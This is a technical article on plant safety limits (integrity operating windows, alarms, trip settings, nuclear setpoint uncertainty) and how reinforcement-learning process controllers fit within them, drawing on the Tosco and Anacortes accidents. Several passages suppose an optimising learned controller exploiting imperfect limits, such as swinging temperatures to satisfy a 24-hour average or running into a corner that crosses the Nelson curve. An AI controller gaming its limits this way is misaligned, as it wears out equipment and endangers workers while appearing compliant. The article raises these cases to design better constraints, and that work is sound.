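# Integrity operating windows, alarm limits and trip settings around learned process controllers

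## The limits around a process variable and the controller inside them

A refinery or chemical plant runs by keeping hundreds of measured conditions, such as temperatures, pressures and tank levels, near chosen values. Engineers call these conditions process variables. A control system changes them indirectly by adjusting manipulated variables, which are the quantities it can set, such as the opening of a valve or the setpoint (target value) of another controller. In a heated house, the room temperature is a process variable and the opening of the boiler's gas valve is a manipulated variable.

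Engineers set several limits on each important process variable. One protects the equipment from slow damage, one alerts the operator and one shuts the plant down. This arrangement developed alongside conventional controllers, whose behaviour a specialist can largely predict from a few tuning numbers. Some plants now run controllers trained from data, and their engineers have to decide how close to the alarm and shutdown limits these controllers may run the process.

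### The layers of protection

Safety engineers usually draw a plant's protections as concentric rings around the process. The diagram appears in IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries. Ed Marszal, president of the safety consultancy Kenexis, recalls seeing it in handbooks from around 1992.

The innermost layer is the basic process control system (BPCS), which keeps the plant at its normal conditions. It consists of sensors, valves and the computers between them, often a distributed control system (DCS) that operators work from screens. According to HSE, the British safety regulator, companies normally design a BPCS for flexible operation and high production rather than to prevent accidents, and its failure can often lead to accidents. Partly for that reason, engineers give a BPCS little credit when they assess a plant's safeguards.

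Alarms and trips protect the process once normal control has failed. An alarm alerts the operator to an abnormal condition that needs a timely response, and it protects the process only if the operator responds. If the operator does not or cannot act, the safety instrumented system (SIS), a separate set of sensors, logic and valves, brings the process to a safe state, for example by cutting off the feed. Each of its protective actions is a safety instrumented function (SIF), and the value at which a SIF acts is its trip setting. According to HSE's *Control systems*, an older guidance document, process control operates within the normal operating limits, while trips protect the safe operating limits further out. A trip should not normally reset itself, so somebody has to look at the plant before it restarts.

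Mechanical devices belong to the same group. A relief valve opens when pressure overcomes its spring, without electricity or software. Because it responds only to pressure, it won't open if a vessel overheats while its pressure stays normal.

The rings beyond these deal with a release that has already happened. Water sprays and scrubbers reduce its consequences, then the plant's fire brigade responds, followed by the public emergency services.

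One habit can disable several of the rings, even though the drawing shows them as separate. *Process Safety Beacon*, a bulletin of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), describes a plant that handled a slurry that tended to solidify when it stopped moving. To keep it moving, staff ran the pressure control in manual and bypassed the high-pressure interlock. The relief valves were also out of action because they had leaked after earlier openings. The resulting accident cost tens of millions of dollars.

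### What a learned controller is

A learned controller learns its rule for choosing actions from data or simulation. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and shifts towards actions with higher rewards. Experimenting on a live plant would be slow and dangerous, so training mostly takes place in a simulator. The refining magazine PTQ (2025) describes one such controller that was trained on hundreds of thousands of simulated runs, some from the plant's recorded history and some hypothetical.

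The finished controller usually acts through equipment that the plant already has. Imubit, a vendor, says its product writes to the existing DCS or to the advanced process control (APC), a layer of software that adjusts many setpoints together. If the controller writes a setpoint, a conventional loop underneath still handles small, fast disturbances, but if it writes a valve position, it replaces that loop.

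One plant has run a controller of the second kind for years. At ENEOS Materials' Yokkaichi works in Japan, operators of a butadiene purification tower used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. The company and its supplier Yokogawa trained a controller on a simulator. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in those they accepted, before the team connected it to the valves. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), a Yokogawa-sponsored article, reports a first run of 35 days without a manual takeover, more than four years of operation since, and about 40% less steam than under manual control. The existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could return to conventional control at any time. Operators were uneasy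 at first. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall operators telephoning during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the controller, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

This is good evidence that a learned controller can run a real unit for a long time inside conventional protections. It is weaker evidence about reactors, because a rise in reaction temperature can cause a further rise, while a rise in liquid level does not. Such cases are still uncommon. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) finds a persistent gap between successes in simulation and use in industry, and predicts that these methods will add to classical control rather than replace it. When parts of the main functional-safety standard were still drafts, HSE asked companies to treat any learning system in direct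 control of a process as novel and to assess its risks accordingly.

### The example reactor

This example uses an invented reactor with illustrative numbers. Heated feed reacts as it flows through a vessel packed with catalyst. The reaction gives off heat, so the stream leaves hotter than it entered. A learned controller holds the outlet temperature near 390 °C by writing an inlet temperature setpoint to a conventional loop in the BPCS, which moves a valve on the feed heater. The vessel's design temperature, which its designers used to calculate the strength of the walls, is 450 °C. Every limit on the outlet temperature has to fit into the 60 °C between the operating and design temperatures.

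Exothermic reactors are hard to control because heat speeds up the reaction and the reaction makes more heat. In January 1997, a hydrocracker, a refinery unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter fuels with hydrogen, overheated at the Tosco refinery in California. An outlet pipe burst, and the explosion killed one worker. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 1998) reported that an increase of 20 °F (11 °C) almost doubled the reaction rate in this unit. The reactors normally ran at 343–366 °C, the high-temperature alarms in the catalyst were set at 416 °C, and written procedures required emergency depressuring at 427 °C. *Seven minutes to failure* (Abhari and Tomlinson, 2023) gives the design temperature as 452 °C.

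### Why a clamp on the controller does not hold the process

The simplest restraint on a learned controller is a clamp, a few lines of logic in the BPCS that hold any value the controller writes between a minimum and a maximum. A clamp is easy to test and works whatever the controller has learned. However, it limits only the manipulated variable.

In the example there are three temperatures to keep apart: the inlet setpoint that the controller writes, the actual inlet temperature and the outlet temperature. The clamp fixes the range of the first exactly. The second depends on whether the heater loop can follow its setpoint. The third depends on the reaction as well. If little heat escapes through the walls, then in steady running

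T_out = T_in + ΔT,

where ΔT is the temperature rise that the reaction causes. The clamp acts only on the first term on the right.

Disturbances act on ΔT. A feed richer in reactant, a lower flow or a fresher catalyst can all raise it. If ΔT grows by 25 °C while the inlet temperature stays the same, the outlet goes from 390 °C to 415 °C even though the clamp has worked perfectly. Something close to this happened at Tosco, and no limit on the inlet temperature would have prevented it. In EPA's table of logged temperatures, the reactor outlet rose from 641 °F to 761 °F (339 °C to 405 °C) in a hundred seconds, while the inlet reading stayed at 632 °F (333 °C). A hot spot had formed in the fourth of five catalyst beds and spread into the fifth. During those hundred seconds, an operator worried about losing temperature closed the valve that fed cold hydrogen to the fifth bed.

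The process gain, the number of degrees the outlet eventually moves for each degree at the inlet, also changes. From the equation above, it equals 1 + dΔT/dT_in, and the second term varies with temperature, feed and catalyst condition. If engineers choose a clamp when the gain is 2 and the gain later rises to 4, each degree the clamp allows at the inlet moves the outlet by four degrees instead of two, so the outlet range is twice the one they considered safe.

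Delay causes a less obvious difficulty. In *Analysis of Instability in an Industrial Ammonia Reactor*, Morud and Skogestad modelled a German reactor with three catalyst beds. In 1989, after a drop in pressure, its temperatures had begun to swing between about 300 °C and 500 °C. In their model, a temperature change takes nearly six minutes to travel through the beds. When the inlet gets hotter, the outlet at first gets cooler, because more of the reactant is used up near the inlet and less remains to react further down. This shortage reaches the outlet long before the heat does.

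The same mechanism is dangerous in reverse. Colder feed reacts less at the front of the bed and carries its unused reactant into catalyst that is still hot. The resulting temporary temperature rise is called wrong-way behaviour, and *Wrong-way behavior of a catalytic packed-bed reactor* reports that it can damage the catalyst or start a runaway. A theoretical study, *Transient temperature excursions in adiabatic packed bed reactors. The pseudohomogeneous model*, found that the peak can go well above the temperature rise that the reaction would produce in steady running. So a learned controller that responds to a hot outlet by sharply cutting the inlet setpoint could make the reactor hotter for several minutes, even if the setpoint never reaches its clamp. Limiting how fast the setpoint may change would help, because the harm comes from the suddenness of the drop, but it would not protect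 against a disturbance in the feed.

An obvious reply is to give the controller the outlet limit itself as a constraint. Model predictive control, a well-established form of APC, already does this: at each step it uses a model of the plant to compute the best moves that keep the predicted variables within their limits. Sometimes no such moves exist. An unexpectedly large disturbance can make it impossible to keep the plant within its constraints, as *Advanced Discrete-Time Control Methods for Industrial Applications* (2015) explains, and the calculation then has no solution. The book's advice is to avoid hard constraints on outputs. The common remedy, which *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) also uses, is to soften the limit into a penalty. For an upper limit T_max on the outlet, the controller adds

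β · max(T_out − T_max, 0)

to the cost it minimises, where β is a positive weight. The penalty is zero below the limit and grows with each degree above it. The controller can now always compute a move, but the limit has become a strong preference. A penalty in the reward of a reinforcement-learning controller has the same character, and there the preference is only as good as the training.

Tightening the clamp limits how much a controller can help as well as how much harm it can do. When the setpoint reaches the end of its permitted range, the controller can do no more in that direction, even if the outlet is still moving the wrong way. Morud and Skogestad describe the equivalent in their reactor, where a fully closed cooling valve leaves no further way to raise the temperature and the reaction may die out.

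### The limits from the outside in

The table lists the limits on the example's outlet temperature, starting at the vessel wall. Only the design temperature has a value so far.

| Limit | What it protects | Who or what acts | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design temperature (450 °C) | The strength of the vessel | Nobody; the other limits start from it | Not applicable |
| Safe operating limit | People, and the containment of the contents | The SIS or the operator | Immediately |
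| Trip setting | The safe operating limit | A SIF | Seconds |
| Integrity operating window (IOW) | The life of the equipment | Operators, engineers or inspectors, depending on the level of the limit | From immediately to weeks |
| Alarm limit | The chance to correct a fault before the trip | The operator | Minutes |
| Fallback line | The alarm, from a learned controller that is doing badly | Logic that hands over to conventional control | Seconds |
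| Controller envelope | The conditions in which engineers have approved the learned controller | The controller and its clamps | Every control step |

The order of the rows is only a guide. The SIF acts as soon as the temperature reaches the trip setting, whereas an IOW often concerns duration, because it marks conditions in which equipment degrades faster than expected if they last long enough. Steel that is unharmed by a minute at high temperature may lose years of life if the outlet runs a few degrees high all winter. The IOW can therefore lie below the alarm limit, and a controller that holds the outlet just under that limit for months may breach the IOW without triggering an alarm. Software that reports only the number of crossings would not show how long the breach lasted. *Alarm management's powerful infrastructure extends to many other important uses* (Hollifield) includes time spent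 outside each boundary among its useful reports.

Trips can include a time delay too. Marszal gives the example of a fired heater that loses flow through its tubes. The tubes may take many minutes or even hours to fail, so some companies delay the shutdown and let the BPCS turn the burners down first.

Some limits move with the process, which further changes the order of the limits. At Tosco, the procedure required operators to depressure the reactor if any temperature exceeded 427 °C or rose 28 °C above normal. The reactor normally ran at 343–366 °C, so the second limit was 371–394 °C, well below the fixed alarm at 416 °C. The monitoring system had another alarm for any point more than 28 °C away from the average, but an operator relying only on the fixed alarm would have heard it after the procedure already required depressuring.

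## Integrity operating windows and the damage they prevent

The steel around a hot process wears out at a rate that depends on how the plant runs. Acids and sulfur compounds corrode it from the surface, and long service at high temperature can weaken it from within. Engineers plan inspections and repairs for a certain rate of wear, and IOWs help keep the actual rate close to it.

The usual guidance on integrity operating windows (IOWs) is Recommended Practice 584 (RP 584) from the American Petroleum Institute, the US oil industry's trade association. The second and current edition, *Integrity Operating Windows* (2021), defines IOWs as limits on process variables that can affect the integrity of equipment if operation strays outside them for a predetermined time.

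RP 584 does not cover the design pressure and temperature of vessels, limits that only protect product quality, or some kinds of damage caused by short, unforeseen upsets. One example of such damage is the cracking of certain stainless steels while a unit is shut down, which plants prevent with a soda ash wash. Equipment can therefore be damaged even if a plant stays inside every IOW.

### From a damage mechanism to a limit

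Setting integrity operating windows starts with a team of corrosion, materials and process engineers, who go through the unit and identify how each stream could damage the equipment that contains it. Davis, in *Implementing an ‘Integrity Operating Window’ Program*, recommends marking the possible damage on the process flow diagram, with one colour for each group of equipment that has similar materials, conditions and kinds of damage.

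For each damage mechanism, the team then looks for the variables that drive it, especially those that someone can measure and change. It sets a limit at the point where the damage would become unacceptably fast. It also ranks the possible failures by likelihood and consequence, and records who must do what when a variable crosses its limit.

The top of a crude distillation tower is an example of the whole sequence. The tower separates crude oil by boiling, and the vapour leaving the top condenses in a drum along with some water. Acidic water corrodes the steel, so the damage mechanism is acid corrosion, the variable is the pH of the water, and the limit is a minimum pH. As a response to low pH, CEP (2020), the magazine of AIChE, suggests that operators check the pump that injects neutraliser, then add more neutraliser or wash water. Inspectors may then examine the nearby pipes for local corrosion.

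These limits also support the inspection schedule. Many refineries use risk-based inspection, in which engineers predict how fast each item will deteriorate and inspect the riskiest items most often. The engineers assume certain operating conditions until the next planned shutdown and use the IOWs to check that those conditions still hold. A new controller that runs the unit hotter can make the schedule wrong even if no equipment breaks. Davis notes that even a slight rise in temperature can increase a corrosion rate significantly.

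### Critical, standard and informational limits

RP 584 sorts IOWs into three levels, mainly by how quickly damage follows.

Equipment can deteriorate rapidly when a variable passes a critical limit, so the operator must bring the variable back within the limit at once. The acidity of the water at the top of the crude tower is one such variable. Plants often put alarms on these limits.

Beyond a standard limit, damage builds up over a longer period, and there is usually time to plan a response. CEP's example is sulfur in the feed to a crude unit. Above about 260 °C, more sulfur speeds up sulfidation, a reaction between sulfur compounds and iron that thins the steel. A refinery that buys a more sulfurous crude does not have to shut down immediately, but it can't process that crude indefinitely on the old inspection plan. Davis's example is a hot spot on the skin of a furnace tube, which could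 eventually make the tube fail.

Informational limits apply to variables that operators often cannot readily control. Engineers use trends in these variables to adjust inspections and forecasts. One example is nitrogen in the feed, which contributes to the formation of ammonia. The ammonia combines with chlorides to form ammonium chloride, a salt that can pit the metal.

Some companies call a critical limit a safe operating limit, and a standard limit a reliability limit or key operating limit. Hall (2024), in *Managing an IOW Implementation Program from Development to Sustainment*, draws the levels as coloured zones around the target range. In the yellow zone the equipment may not reach its design life, though there is no immediate danger. The orange zone, at the safe operating limit, calls for immediate action and an engineering assessment of whether the equipment is still fit for service.

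Davis sets the limit level by the risk ranking as well as the speed of damage, because slow damage can end in a sudden and deadly rupture. High-risk failures get critical limits, medium-risk failures get standard limits and low-risk failures get informational limits.

### Why duration matters

Suppose the engineers find one slow damage mechanism in the wall of the example reactor, and its rate doubles with every 15 °C rise. They calculate that a wall held at 400 °C would just reach its intended life of 25 years. They set a standard limit of 400 °C, measured as a 24-hour average, and a critical limit of 440 °C. These numbers are illustrative.

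The rate of damage at an outlet temperature T, compared with the rate at 400 °C, is then

r(T) = 2^((T − 400)/15).

At the normal 390 °C the rate is 0.63, so the wall ages by about 15 hours in a day. At 405 °C the rate is 1.26, so a controller that held the outlet there continuously would use up the 25-year life in about 20 years, perhaps without triggering an alarm.

If a reaction yields more product at higher temperature, an optimising controller can hold the reactor a few degrees hot for months, more steadily than a person would. Operators seldom have a reason to do this, but people have done it deliberately. A 1999 corrosion review at a refinery in Anacortes, Washington, called it "economically attractive" to run older reactors and heat exchangers up to their limits for hydrogen damage.

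Different measures of the time spent hot can disagree. The table applies three of them to four possible days in the example. The last column gives the wear as a number of days at 400 °C.

| Outlet temperature over the day | 24-hour average | Hours above 400 °C | Life used, in days at 400 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 390 °C throughout | 390 °C | 0 | 0.63 |
| 405 °C throughout | 405 °C | 24 | 1.26 |
| 12 hours at 380 °C, 12 hours at 420 °C | 400 °C | 12 | 1.46 |
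| 23 hours at 390 °C, 1 hour at 440 °C | 392 °C | 1 | 0.87 |

The average is easy to compute and explain, and brief disturbances that do little harm barely change it. But it can miss damage, as in the third row, where it stays at the limit while the temperature swings between 380 °C and 420 °C. These swings do the most damage of the four cases because the extra damage in the hot hours outweighs the saving in the cool ones. Counting the hours above 400 °C would detect the swings, but an hour at 401 °C would count the same as an hour at 440 °C. The weighted sum in the last column is the best measure of wear if the engineers have identified the right mechanism and know its rate.

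The average is good enough for operators, because they would not normally swing a reactor by 40 °C to satisfy a formula. A learned controller might do so if the gain from running hot exceeded the loss from running cool, so it is safer to give the controller the weighted sum as well as the average.

### Giving the controller a limit on time

Davis describes standard limits as alerts to operations staff and reliability specialists, usually with a timeframe. A controller needs this information in numerical form to act on it.

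For a 24-hour average, the number is the temperature that the outlet may still average over the next few hours. If M is the average over the past 24 − h hours, the average over the next h hours must not exceed

(24 × 400 − (24 − h) × M) / h.

With h = 4, if the outlet has averaged 398 °C over the past 20 hours, it may average up to 410 °C over the next four. If it has averaged 402 °C, the limit for the next four hours is 390 °C. A 4 °C difference in the past average therefore changes the permitted average by 20 °C.

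The weighted sum can work as a yearly budget. At each time step, the control system adds r(T) × Δt to a running total, where Δt is the length of the step. The engineers might allow as much wear each year as 365 days at 400 °C would cause. If the reactor has used 200 of these equivalent days after 182 calendar days, 165 remain for the other 183. The average rate for the rest of the year must be no more than 165/183, or 0.90, which corresponds to a steady temperature of about 398 °C.

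The controller needs this running total as an input, both in training and on the plant. Temperatures, flows and valve positions could be identical on two afternoons when only one has any allowance left for running hot, and a controller given only current measurements could not distinguish the two. The training simulator must therefore track the total too, and must start some runs with the allowance nearly used up, or the controller will not be trained for that situation.

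The count belongs in the BPCS, outside the learned controller, because the wall keeps ageing while an operator runs the reactor by hand, and the count must be kept when the company retrains or replaces the controller. The BPCS can also use the count to lower the highest outlet temperature that the controller may target. As with any clamp, this doesn't guarantee the outlet temperature, but a standard limit allows time to correct an exceedance.

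### Variables measured once a week

A running count needs a continuous measurement, but many IOW variables, such as feed composition, are measured in samples that a technician carries to a laboratory. CEP treats weekly sampling as normal for some of these variables. A controller that acts once a minute makes 10,080 moves between weekly samples.

Suppose a learned controller on a crude tower is rewarded for saving energy and starts running the top of the tower slightly cooler to do so. More water may then condense there, and it may be acidic, while temperatures, pressures and flows all look normal. If the laboratory measures the pH once a week, corrosion could continue for days before anybody knew. Even then, the controller could not respond to the corrosion unless someone had connected the laboratory result to it.

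The plant's older samples are a poor guide to this risk because they reflect how people used to run the unit. CEP reports that some refiners want at least 12 samples as a baseline for a new IOW, and suggests taking them three times a week for four weeks before returning to weekly sampling. The same schedule would make sense after a learned controller takes over. CEP also allows less frequent sampling after two years or more if everyone concerned agrees and documents the decision, but a change of controller is a good reason to reopen that decision.

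Some plants use a model called a soft sensor to estimate a laboratory value from continuous measurements, so that the controller has a value to use between samples. But the soft sensor was also fitted to data from the old way of running, and it may be least accurate in the conditions that a new controller moves the plant toward. A cruder precaution is to keep the manipulated variables within the ranges they covered when sample results were good, and to widen those ranges only after new results have come back.

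### Limits on two variables together

Engineers usually set a separate minimum and maximum for each variable. On a graph of two variables, these limits form a rectangle. Some kinds of damage depend on a combination of variables, and then the safe region has a different shape.

High-temperature hydrogen attack is the best-known case. In hot equipment under pressure, hydrogen splits into single atoms small enough to move into the steel. There they react with carbon to form methane. The methane molecules are too large to escape, so pressure builds inside the metal and opens tiny fissures, which can join into cracks. The steel also loses the carbon that gives it strength.

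Refiners predict this damage with the Nelson curves, which George Nelson first drew in 1949 from the industry's experience of failures. Each type of steel has its own curve on a graph of temperature against hydrogen partial pressure. Partial pressure is the share of the total pressure that one gas contributes, so in a gas at 500 psi that is half hydrogen, the hydrogen partial pressure is 250 psi. Hydrogen attack is possible above a steel's curve and not predicted below it. Carbon steel, the cheapest and most vulnerable, has the lowest curve.

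Over much of the graph, the permitted temperature falls as the hydrogen pressure rises. If T_N(p) is the temperature on the curve at hydrogen partial pressure p, the condition for safe running is

T < T_N(p).

A rectangle with limits T_max and p_max lies entirely below the curve only if its top corner (T_max, p_max) does. That rules out higher temperatures that would be acceptable with little hydrogen. If engineers raise T_max to allow them, the corner crosses the curve, and a controller can then bring the steel into the damaging region while keeping each variable within its own limit. An optimising controller may well operate in that corner if both heat and hydrogen improve the product.

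The remedy is to calculate the margin T_N(p) − T in the BPCS and give it to the controller as a variable with its own minimum. The margin is reliable only if the curve T_N and the measurements of p and T are reliable, and at Anacortes all three failed.

### The Anacortes rupture

The Tesoro refinery at Anacortes had a naphtha hydrotreater, a unit that uses hydrogen to remove sulfur and other impurities from a light oil. Six heat exchangers, in two parallel banks of three, used the hot stream leaving the reactor to warm the incoming feed. Deposits built up in the exchangers, and about every six months workers took one bank out of service for cleaning while the other kept running.

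Shortly after midnight on 2 April 2010, seven workers were bringing a cleaned bank of heat exchangers back into service when the middle exchanger of the other bank burst. Hydrogen and naphtha at more than 260 °C escaped and caught fire, and all seven died. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) reported in *Catastrophic Rupture of Heat Exchanger* (2014) that hydrogen attack had cracked the carbon steel along its welds over 38 years of service. The matching exchanger in the cleaned bank had not burst, but one crack ran more than halfway around it and more than a third of the way through the wall.

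Nobody knew how hot the two middle exchangers ran, because the refinery measured temperatures where the streams entered and left each bank but not between the exchangers. CSB found a single reading from that position, 235 °C, taken on the outside of the metal in October 1998. Corrosion specialists reviewed the unit in 1990, 1999, 2003 and 2008, relying mainly on design figures. The design temperature profile put the hot end of the middle exchangers at 262 °C, below the Nelson curve, but the exchangers ran hotter as deposits built up on the tubes and reduced heat transfer. All the reviews also wrongly recorded a protective stainless steel lining over the whole shell, when it covered only the hottest of four sections.

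The refinery's procedure required accurate measurements on equipment operating within 14 °C (25 °F) or 25 psi of the Nelson curve, but nobody could tell which equipment that was without measurements. In 1995 Shell, which then owned the refinery, had assessed changes that could raise the hydrogen partial pressure in the exchangers, but it did not consider how this would affect the steel.

CSB used a computer model to reconstruct conditions on ten days of operation between 2007 and 2010, some with clean exchangers and some with dirty ones. It adjusted the assumed deposits until the model's outlet temperatures matched the recorded ones, with an average error of 2.5%. According to the model, the hottest section had at times run above the curve. That section was undamaged, probably because of its lining. The rupture began in steel with modeled temperatures just below the curve, and the coolest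 damaged weld had modeled temperatures 39–67 °C below it.

These temperatures are estimates that depend on how the deposits were spread among the exchangers, which CSB had to assume from workers' descriptions. CSB also learned of at least eight recent refinery incidents in which carbon steel had reportedly suffered hydrogen attack below the curve. CSB's later alert, *Preventing High Temperature Hydrogen Attack (HTHA)*, adds that the curves then in use had omitted several known failures. Better instruments at Anacortes would probably have led to an inspection, because the company's rules required one for equipment operating close to the curve. But CSB warns that inspectors can easily miss this kind of damage. A controller that always kept the process below the published curve would still have been running exchangers with damaged steel.

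CSB therefore asked API to replace the boundary for carbon steel with a simpler and stricter one, and to make companies verify their actual operating conditions. The proposed rule bans carbon steel wherever the temperature exceeds 204 °C (400 °F) and the hydrogen partial pressure exceeds 50 psi. The rule is easy to check, but the region it permits is not a rectangle either, because one variable may be high as long as the other is low. For example, it allows 260 °C with 40 psi of hydrogen and 193 °C with 300 psi, but not the point halfway between them, about 227 °C and 170 psi. A controller that moved in a straight line between the two permitted conditions would therefore break the rule.

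CSB also recommended that Tesoro link its IOWs to its hazard analyses and corrosion reviews, and revalidate the IOWs at least every five years instead of every ten. The corrosion review team was to establish how each piece of operating data had been obtained, what it represented, and whether it covered unusual operations as well as routine ones. The same check would be useful before training a controller on a plant's historical data. After the accident, Tesoro installed exchangers made of more resistant steel, with extra instruments and an advanced process control system to reduce the deposits.

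### Minutes and hours above the critical limit

The example reactor's critical limit of 440 °C is 10 °C below the vessel's design temperature. At 440 °C, the assumed damage rate is 6.3 times the rate at 400 °C. Ten minutes at 440 °C therefore do about as much damage to the wall as an hour at 400 °C, and ten hours do as much as more than two and a half days at 400 °C. A very short excursion may do less damage than this rate implies, because thick steel warms slowly. A wall 10 cm thick takes roughly a quarter of an hour to heat through.

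By that arithmetic, even ten hours would use up little of a 25-year life. The limit is critical for other reasons. The doubling rule describes one mechanism near normal conditions, and at 440 °C a faster one may take over. Hot steel is also weaker. Above all, the reaction speeds up as it gets hotter, and only 10 °C remain before the vessel exceeds its design temperature. When the outlet passes 440 °C, nobody can know whether it will stay there for two minutes or two hours, so the response has to begin at once.

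The duration of an excursion matters more for what happens afterwards. If it lasted a few minutes, Hall's engineering assessment can be short. The engineers confirm the peak temperature, check that no part of the vessel went above 450 °C and add the wear to the running total. After several hours, the whole wall has been at a temperature outside the assumptions of the inspection plan. The engineers then have to recalculate the remaining life, and they may want to inspect the vessel before it returns to normal service.

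This reasoning assumes that the steel is undamaged. On the night of the Anacortes accident, the temperature of the feed leaving the bank that burst rose by about 42 °C in three minutes. The CSB thinks that this rise and the mechanical stress of the start-up most likely explain why the exchanger failed when it did. The same bank had survived larger rises of about 56 °C, over ten minutes in February 2008 and over four minutes in August 2009. On the night it burst, the exchanger was within its design temperature and pressure.

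## Trip settings worked back from the hazard

Engineers choose a trip setting by starting at the hazard and working backwards. In the example reactor, the hazard limit is the design temperature of 450 °C. Above that, the designers' calculation of the vessel's strength no longer applies, though the vessel would not necessarily burst. The trip setting has to be far enough below 450 °C for the SIF to stop the temperature rise before it reaches the limit, even if the thermometer reads low.

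### What IEC 61511 requires

IEC 61511 requires companies to describe their SIFs in a safety requirements specification. Clause 10.3.2 lists 29 items for this document, including the SIF's response time and the range, accuracy and trip settings of its measurements. *Safety Requirement Specification*, a summary by the consultancy Cholarisk, also lists the safe state, the expected causes of demands and the highest acceptable rate of spurious trips.

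These requirements are in Part 1, whose current edition dates from 2016 and was amended in 2017. IEC (2026) still included that edition in its February 2026 pack of the whole series. The committee is preparing a new edition and intends to change the rule on response time, among other things.

Under the present rule, a SIF must bring the process to a safe state within the process safety time. That time runs from a failure in the process or the BPCS to the hazardous event that would follow if the SIF did not act. Ed Marszal of Kenexis, who sits on the committee, considers this a poor basis for design because much of that time has passed before the SIF can act.

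His example is a reactor whose coolant pump fails. Some coolant keeps flowing at first, then the temperature must climb through its normal range and warm the thermowell, a metal sleeve that protects the thermometer. The process safety time starts when the pump fails, but the SIF cannot start until the thermometer reading reaches the trip setting. The committee therefore plans to use a maximum equipment response time (MERT), which starts at that later moment.

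PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) expresses the same distinction as a sum:

process safety time = time to trip + available SIF response time.

A SIF is fast enough if its actual response time is shorter than the second term.

### What the response time includes

The SIF's equipment accounts for part of the response time. PTQ gives 5–40 seconds as typical for a thermowell, and 0.5–1 second per inch of valve diameter for a shutdown valve driven by compressed air. Marszal's standard specification is 10 seconds for a whole SIF: one for the sensor, one for the logic and eight for the valve. He starts the clock after the thermowell has warmed up, so the warm-up time has to be added to his figures for a temperature trip.

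Marszal wants engineers to specify a response time for each component as well as for the whole SIF. A valve supplier who knows only that the SIF must act within 10 seconds cannot tell how much of that time the valve may use. A 30-inch valve might need 30 seconds to close, and the engineers have to check that the process allows that long.

The process also adds delay. Suppose the example SIF shuts off the reactant and leaves an inert gas flowing to carry the heat away. Reactant already in the bed keeps reacting, and the hot catalyst keeps heating the gas. With illustrative figures of 40 seconds for the thermowell and thermometer, 1 second for the logic, 9 seconds for the valve and 250 seconds for the process, the response time is 300 seconds, or 5 minutes, and a faster valve would cut it by less than 9 seconds.

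Equipment also slows with age as deposits insulate thermowells and make valves stick. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, argues that the response must still be fast enough at the end of the equipment's service. If the sensor, logic and valve together take 25 seconds when new and slow by 7% a year, they take about 50 seconds after ten years. The 50 seconds in the example therefore has to be the response time at the end of service, and technicians have to measure the response time during tests to check whether it is slowing as expected.

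### The formula and the 435 °C setting

For a variable that is dangerous when high, the trip setting is

T_trip = T_hazard − R × t − U,

where R is the worst credible rate of rise, t is the response time and U is the measurement uncertainty. The example reactor has a hazard limit of 450 °C, a rate of 2 °C per minute, a response time of 5 minutes and an uncertainty of 5 °C, all illustrative. The result is

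450 − (2 × 5) − 5 = 435 °C.

In the worst case, the thermometer reads 5 °C low and the SIF acts when the outlet is really at 440 °C. The temperature then rises another 10 °C, to a peak of 450 °C, before the shutdown takes effect. The outlet is above the critical IOW limit of 440 °C for a few minutes, so engineers may have to assess the vessel even after a trip that worked as designed.

At 2 °C per minute, the outlet takes 30 minutes to rise from its normal 390 °C to 450 °C. This is the process safety time if the rise starts at once. The outlet reaches the trip setting after 22.5 minutes, which leaves 7.5 minutes. Dearden, however, uses "process safety time" for only these 7.5 minutes. An engineer who took the 30 minutes as the time available to the SIF would overestimate it by a factor of four.

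### The rate of rise near a runaway

Multiplying a rate by a time assumes that the rate is constant, which it seldom is in an exothermic reactor.

Suppose the outlet is rising at 2 °C per minute when it reaches 435 °C, and that this rate doubles with every further 11 °C, roughly as the reaction rate did in the Tosco hydrocracker. Over 5 minutes the outlet then rises by about 16 °C, instead of the 10 °C it would rise at a constant rate, and reaches 451 °C even if the thermometer is perfect. R therefore has to be the highest average rate over the whole response time, including the acceleration. The slope measured at the trip setting is too low.

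Simple calculations are often conservative for other equipment. Chevron's *Process Safety Time* (2026) compares hand calculations with dynamic simulations for two high-pressure trips. The hand calculation gave 5.5 seconds for a separator and the simulation gave 15.3. For a scrubber upstream of a compressor, they gave 4.6 and 6.0 seconds. One likely reason is that gas flows into a vessel more slowly as the pressure there rises, so assuming a constant rate overstates the danger. Assuming a constant rate understates the danger of a runaway reaction, so a dynamic simulation is worth the extra work there.

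Some runaways are too fast for any practical trip setting to stop. At Tosco the outlet temperature rose by about 40 °C per minute. With that rate and a 5-minute response, the formula gives a trip setting of 245 °C, far below the example reactor's normal temperature of 390 °C. The setting falls to 390 °C when the rate reaches 11 °C per minute. A reactor that can heat up faster than this needs a quicker way to stop the reaction, or sensors inside the bed that detect the temperature rise before it reaches the outlet.

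### How the nuclear industry calculates uncertainty

The 5 °C of measurement uncertainty covers several separate errors. The nuclear industry has the most developed method for combining them, which it built after a long run of problems. According to the International Society of Automation (ISA, 2000), US plants filed many reports in the 1970s because their trip settings had drifted out of the permitted range. The standard that followed is now ISA's *Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* (ANSI/ISA-67.04.01, 2018). According to its preface, the most common reason for such violations was too small a margin. Some plants had left no margin between the trip setting and the limit.

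The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts the 2018 standard in its Regulatory Guide 1.105, NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021). The method starts from the difference between the setpoint, which is the nuclear term for a trip setting, and the trip point, which is the true value at which the trip acts. An earlier draft, NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2014), defines the relationship as

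trip point = measured setpoint + unknown error.

Technicians can never know the trip point exactly, so they need to choose a setpoint whose trip point will almost always be acceptable. The table applies the method's main terms to the example reactor.

| Nuclear term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | The value that the process must not exceed | 450 °C |
| Analytical limit | The value at which the safety analysis assumes the trip acts | 440 °C |
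| Limiting trip setpoint | The highest value at which technicians may leave the setting | 435 °C |
| Allowable value | The highest value at which they may find it at the next test | 436 °C |

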